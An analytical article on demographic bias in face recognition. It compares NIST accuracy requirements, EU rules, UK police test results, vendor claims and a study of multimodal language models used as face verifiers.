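The 25% limit is stricter for every product except Hedgehog, which could reject one group two times in three and still meet it. A limit relative to the overall rate becomes loose when that rate is very high, so NIST's absolute limits have to apply as well.

Document checks have looser limits. They may reject up to 10% of genuine documents and accept up to 10% of fraudulent ones, and NIST sets no limit on the difference between groups. A system that wrongly rejected 10% of documents and 1% of faces, the most allowed, would turn away 10.9% of genuine applicants (1 − 0.90 × 0.99), slightly more than Marmot did. If one group's driving licences were harder to read, the 25% rule would not cover the resulting gap.

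For logging in to an existing account, a separate volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, with sex and skin tone as the groups to consider. Unlike the 25% rule, this limit doesn't depend on the make-up of the test. NIST recommends an FNMR under 5%. It also requires a second factor, such as possession of a physical device, and an alternative for people who can't or won't use biometrics.

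Auditors can now check services against the latest NIST revision, using assessment criteria published in 2026 by the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services (Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*). Private certification has been less strict about demographic differences. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies biometric components for phones and identity checks, made evaluating them optional in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024).

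### Verification in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use. This means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by searching a database. The list expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be, because lawmakers considered verification likely to have only a minor effect on people's fundamental rights compared with remote identification.

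Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems have to examine their data for possible biases and, where appropriate, tell customers how the system performs for particular groups. A company that sells a selfie check has no such duty under the high-risk rules, even if banks use the check to decide who can open an account. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to it. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on police use of live identification in public places has applied since February 2025, with exceptions such as searching for missing people.

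According to *Position*, the Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers from outside the EU at its external borders, must verify faces with an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%. The paper lists no separate limit for any demographic group.

### Police searches in Britain, a test of identification

Police forces search databases, so the error rates of these searches are not comparable with the FMRs and FNMRs of a verification system. The usual measure is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for someone who isn't in the database that return a candidate at or above the threshold.

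In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use with live cameras. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, but at lower thresholds Black people set off significantly more false alerts. At 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000, there was about one false alert for every 6,000 people passing the camera. With so few errors, the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups.

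The laboratory's results for a different system, which police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database, appeared in December 2025. At a lower threshold setting, the FPIR was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The combined figure for Black people hides a large difference between the sexes. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, about 25 times the 0.4% for Black men. Even the rate for Black men was ten times the rate for white people.

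Police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024, the Guardian reported. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the gap, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Those figures include both correct and incorrect matches, so they don't show how many useful leads the forces lost. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would try it out early in 2026. That finding is reassuring only if the test behind it included enough searches to detect a bias.

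In the United States, regulators have acted after people were harmed. The Federation of American Scientists describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to flag suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted or expelled some of them. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, citing inadequate safeguards and higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

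As Amazon's objection to the ACLU test implied, a group's FPIR also depends on who is in the gallery. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, call this the watchlist imbalance effect. For a person from group x, searched against N_x people from the same group and N_y from another, the chance of at least one false match is

P(x) = 1 − (1 − FMR_xx)^N_x × (1 − FMR_xy)^N_y

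where FMR_xx is the false match rate within the group and FMR_xy is the rate between the groups. In MORPH, with the ArcFace network, they found that the rate was almost four times as high between two women as between two men, and about ten times lower between a woman and a man than within either sex. The table applies the formula to invented rates of similar proportions (4 in a million for two women, 1 in a million for two men, 0.1 in a million for a mixed pair) and a gallery of 10,000.

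| Gallery | FPIR, women | FPIR, men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% women | 2.0% | 0.55% | 3.7 |
| 90% women | 3.5% | 0.19% | 19 |
| 10% women | 0.49% | 0.91% | 0.54 |

Every row uses the same algorithm, yet a fourfold gap in verification grows to 19-fold in one gallery and reverses in another. Drozdowski and colleagues found the same pattern in actual searches on about 13,000 people. The formula somewhat overestimated the rates but closely predicted the ratio between the sexes.

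Police galleries contain far more men than women, which should make women's rates look better than they would in a balanced gallery. Identity services that search for duplicate accounts face the same problem. NIST requires them to have a person review a match before turning an applicant away and to test with a gallery at least 90% as large as the real one, but the size rule does not cover who is in the gallery.

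## How large the gaps are in current algorithms

NIST still finds false match rates that differ between groups by factors of ten to several hundred in its tests of current algorithms, as it did in 2019. Gaps in false non-match rates are much smaller. NIST's 2025 rules allow a face verification system to perform at most 25% worse for any group than for everyone together.

### NIST's running table

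NIST publishes a table of group differences for the algorithms in its ongoing verification test. It last updated the table on 5 March 2025 but has since added more algorithms to the main test report.

To measure the FMR, NIST compares good frontal portraits of two different people who share a sex, an age band and a region of birth. There are 50 such groups (two sexes, five age bands and five regions). For each algorithm, NIST uses the same threshold for all the groups, set to give an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000.

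To compare two regions, NIST takes the FMR for each of the ten combinations of age band and sex, a₁ to a₁₀ in one region and e₁ to e₁₀ in the other, and divides the geometric means:

ratio = (a₁ × … × a₁₀)^(1/10) / (e₁ × … × e₁₀)^(1/10)

This is the same as the geometric mean of the ten ratios aᵢ/eᵢ. Each ratio compares people of the same age and sex, so a region does not get a higher ratio just because its applicants were older. NIST uses the same method to compare women with men, and people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35.

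To measure the FNMR, NIST compares a medium-quality photograph from airport immigration with a good portrait, at a stricter threshold that gives an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000. These columns cover only regions of birth, so they don't show whether an algorithm rejects women or older people more often.

The "overall" FMR of 3 in 100,000 is lower than the FMR for a typical group. In the March 2025 results, the leading algorithm had an FMR of about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, about twice the overall target, even though this was one of the groups it served best. The overall FMR is therefore not an average of the 50 groups, and NIST must have set the threshold on other pairs, as it did in 2019, when it used mugshots.

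### Ratios among the most accurate algorithms

The same algorithm had an FMR of about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that this was 358 times the rate for the Eastern European men. (The rounded rates give 300.) The Federation also averaged NIST's ratios over the ten best algorithms:

| Groups compared | Average ratio of FMRs |
|---|---|
| West Africa ÷ Eastern Europe | 23 |
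| Women ÷ men | 4.6 |
| Over 65 ÷ 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

If the three effects multiplied, an older West African woman would have an FMR about 307 times that of a young Eastern European man (23 × 4.6 × 2.9). A ratio of 358 is therefore roughly what ordinary gaps by region, sex and age produce together. Because it compares two extreme groups, it is a poor guide to the difference between races in general. For the leading algorithm, the ratio between West Africa and Eastern Europe was 17.

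It is unclear whether the regional figure is for East Africa, as NIST describes the column, or West Africa, as the Federation says. The difference could matter because in 2019 many algorithms had higher FMRs for East Africans.

Grother showed similar results in June 2026 for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. NIST had set the algorithm's threshold for the same overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. The table gives the rates for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country.

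| Country of birth | FMR |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

These men are in the same age band, so the remaining gap, about 6 to 15 times the Polish rate, is associated with country of birth. For Nigerian women over 65, the FMR was about 1 in 72, which is 333 times the Polish men's rate in the table. Another chart in the same talk shows the Polish men's rate as 1 in 16,000, which would make the ratio 222.

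### A factor of 1.5

Brendan Klare, who led the 2012 mugshot study, is now chief scientist of the face recognition company ROC (Rank One Computing). He told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups, far below NIST's figures. The Federation lists several weaknesses in NIST's data that might help explain the difference.

Identity errors, such as one person's visa photographs filed under two names, may be more common in some countries than in others. There is good evidence that labels can change measured error rates. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) introduced a mugshot collection with much better identity labels, and the measured false non-match rates were substantially lower than in earlier editions.

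Identity errors would have to be extremely common to create a 23-fold gap in FMR. Suppose NIST compares one list of people with another list of n people, and a share d of the first list also appears in the second under another name. These duplicates add d/n to the measured FMR. NIST uses more than a billion non-mated pairs. If they are evenly spread, each group has about 20 million, equivalent to comparing two lists of about 4,500 people. If one person in ten had a duplicate, the measured FMR would rise by 2.2 in 100,000, which is substantial compared with the rate of about 7 in 100,000 for Eastern European men. But a group whose true rate was 1.5 times theirs could reach 23 times theirs only if each person appeared in the other list more than six times. Even with lists a tenth as long, about two people in three would need a duplicate.

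Another possible explanation is that cameras and lighting differ between countries. Two dark photographs of different people are more likely to match falsely, as the work on brightness showed, so poor equipment in one country could raise its FMR. The best evidence against this as the main cause is that FMRs on the same photographs differ between algorithms. Several Chinese algorithms had low FMRs on Chinese faces in 2019, and Grother gives CloudWalk's December 2020 algorithm as a further example. If the photographs alone made Chinese faces hard to tell apart, these algorithms should have had high FMRs too. They may just be better at processing unusual photographs, but then a better algorithm could still close the gap.

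Noise is the third possible explanation. The collection probably contains few West African women over 65, and comparing only the best and worst of 50 groups exaggerates any gap. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 358, but they are a much weaker objection to the 23-fold ratio, which combines ten groups in each region. Averaging over ten algorithms helps less than it seems to, because all ten were tested on the same photographs and any quirk in the sample would affect them all.

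None of these explanations seems able to account for a true factor of 1.5 being measured as 23. Klare's figure and NIST's more likely measure different things. NIST compares people born in Africa with people born in Eastern Europe, while a company with mostly American customers might compare Black and white Americans. On US mugshots in 2019, Imperial College London's algorithm had an FMR only 2.5 times as high for Black men as for white men. Klare might also have meant false non-matches, for which ratios above 3 were uncommon in 2019, or impostor pairs not matched by race, which hide most of a gap. ROC's own algorithms may also have smaller gaps than most.

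The Federation reports the 1.5 figure from a private conversation and doesn't give the type of error, the threshold or the groups. Klare's company, ROC, sells the technology and has long promoted its NIST results. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* describes a post in which he broke those results down by demographic group and compared them with competitors'. His estimate may well be right for ROC's customers, but nobody outside the company can check it, and it gives no reason to expect 1.5 from another developer's algorithm.

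### Falling errors and uneven ratios

Overall accuracy has improved. The Federation of American Scientists found that the FNMR in NIST's main verification test fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, with the FMR held at 3 in 100,000. In searches of a mugshot gallery, the miss rate fell by a factor of five. The FNMR therefore halved about every three years, and the miss rate about every two.

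Progress among the leading algorithms may be slowing. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that the leaders had barely changed since January, apart from a strong new entry from ROC. In August, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) described leading algorithms as converging on the established tests and competition as moving to demographic differences and difficult photographs. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the September update brought new leaders but the gaps between groups persisted.

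Better accuracy does not by itself reduce the gap in false matches. NIST resets the threshold for every algorithm to keep the overall FMR at 3 in 100,000, so a better algorithm has a lower FNMR but not necessarily a lower FMR for any group. People with high FMRs benefit only if system owners use the better algorithm to set a stricter threshold. Owners can then reduce false matches for everyone without rejecting more genuine users, though the ratio between groups may grow. Owners who keep an old algorithm get none of these benefits, a risk Grother stressed in his 2026 talk.

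To see how the ratios had changed, the Federation took the 20 most accurate systems in the March 2025 table. They came from 12 companies, eight of which had submitted at least four versions. For each of the eight, the Federation calculated the correlation between a version's date and its ratios by region, sex and age. A negative correlation means the ratio fell over time.

All three ratios fell for ROC, Idemia and Toshiba, rose for SenseTime, and were mixed for the other companies. The Federation took this as a sign, though not proof, that companies can reduce the gaps if they try. Klare, whose company develops algorithms, also said that NIST's results had helped it find and reduce differences between racial groups.

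A correlation shows how steadily a ratio changed, not by how much. Ratios of 23.0, 22.9, 22.8 and 22.7 in four successive versions would give a perfect correlation of −1, although the gap had hardly changed. With only four versions, a correlation must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. All eight companies were among the most accurate, so the analysis does not show what happened to the ratios of less accurate products.

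Other evidence suggests that a developer can combine high accuracy with a small gap, but it comes from a company's announcement. In 2022, Idemia said that NIST's results showed near-identical false match rates between groups for its latest algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. The algorithm ranked fourth in three of NIST's accuracy tests. Idemia also called it more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors. That does not support "near-identical", because half of a competitor's ratio can still be a large gap if the ratio is large. The claim does fit the Federation's finding that Idemia's ratios fell.

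### From good portraits to poor photographs

All the FMR ratios in NIST's table come from good portraits, while police and shops often use much worse images, which can be harder to match. For example, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm for searching mugshots with mugshots missed about one person in 30 when matching kiosk photographs to a visa gallery.

There is a good argument that the gap in false match rate (FMR) should carry over to blurred photographs. NIST attributes the gap to algorithms that score non-mated pairs (photographs of two different people) higher throughout one group than in another. Blur doesn't remove that tendency, but it may raise the scores of non-mated pairs in every group, as very small images and turned heads can. The ratio between the groups' FMRs and the number of extra false matches can then move in opposite directions.

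In the earlier invented example, non-mated scores average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3.72. Poor photographs could raise every non-mated score in this example by 1, or raise group B's by 1.5 because its faces lose more detail.

| Photographs | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | Ratio | Extra false matches in B per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
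| Good | 0.01% | 0.06% | 6.4 | 5 |
| Poor, same effect on both groups | 0.33% | 1.3% | 4.0 | 99 |
| Poor, larger effect on B | 0.33% | 4.3% | 13 | 395 |

In the middle row, the ratio falls but group B has about 18 times as many extra false matches. Very large ratios are impossible once errors are common, because no FMR can exceed 100%. If the best-served group has an FMR of 1%, the ratio can't be above 100, let alone 358. The Federation is therefore right to worry about high ratios on good portraits, but the ratio itself may not carry over to conditions where errors are more common.

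The closest evidence from real images comes from Grother's results for searches of border photographs against a gallery of visa portraits. For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match. With one algorithm, the rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. So an 80-fold gap can occur with mediocre photographs, although the make-up of the gallery affects such figures. Border photographs are still far better than most surveillance stills.

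Gaps in the false non-match rate (FNMR) often come from the photographs, so a small FNMR ratio between groups on good portraits is weak evidence that the gap will be small in a system with poor cameras.

### General-purpose AI models as face verifiers

Some AI models that answer questions about images can also compare faces, although most were not built to do so. In March 2026, researchers at the Idiap Research Institute published *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, the first study of how such models' verification errors differ between groups. They tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Eight were general-purpose, and the ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on faces.

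The researchers showed each model two faces and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be the same person. They divided the rating by 100 to get the similarity score. When they had several images of each person, they averaged the scores of all possible pairs. They dropped one model, LLaVA-NeXT, because it gave only two different scores.

The study used two collections. IJB-C has photographs and video frames of 3,531 people, with an average of about 20 images on each side of a comparison. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) averages about four images per side and has 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated comparisons for each of its four ethnic groups. Because IJB-C was so slow to run, the team used only 10,000 comparisons, which still took about 20 days per model on a powerful graphics processor.

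The main measure was the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. The table lists it for the most accurate model, the best general-purpose model and one of the weakest.

| Model and collection | African | Caucasian | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B, IJB-C | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, IJB-C | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
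| Ovis1.5, IJB-C | 32.7% | 30.4% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| FaceLLM-8B, RFW | 35.3% | 27.9% | 21.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, RFW | 39.6% | 34.6% | 24.4% | 34.1% |
| Ovis1.5, RFW | 52.8% | 49.2% | 45.1% | 49.6% |

Even the best of these models is far less accurate than dedicated face verification software. At an FMR of 0.1% on IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B rejected 76% of mated pairs, while the best algorithm in NIST's test rejects 0.13% at an FMR more than 30 times lower. The two tests use different photographs, but not different enough to explain the gap.

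Caucasian faces had the highest error rate for five of the eight models on IJB-C, which is the opposite of the usual result for dedicated algorithms. This finding is uncertain because the IJB-C sample had only about 670 comparisons between African faces, of which probably only about 210 were non-mated. With that few non-mated pairs, an FMR of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between African and Caucasian faces for FaceLLM-8B. At an FMR of 0.1%, the expected number of false matches among the African pairs is less than one. For two models, the Gini coefficient at that setting was at its maximum, which means only one group had any false matches.

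The RFW result is firmer because African faces had the highest error rate with all eight models, and FaceLLM-8B's 14-point gap between African and East Asian faces is far too large to be chance. Geradts also found the highest FMR for African faces on RFW but not on another balanced collection, so the choice of photographs may explain part of the gap.

The equal error rates use a separate threshold for each group, which can hide a gap. At a shared threshold, FaceLLM-8B's highest and lowest FMRs on RFW differed by 47.8 percentage points and had a ratio of 4.76, which implies rates of about 60% and 13%. Ovis1.5 had a ratio of only 1.1 and the best Gini coefficient on RFW, because it performed close to chance for every group.

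Differences between men and women were smaller, at most 3.8 points in equal error rate on IJB-C. The researchers used a single wording of the question and had not yet tested whether another would change the scores. They also left larger models for later work.
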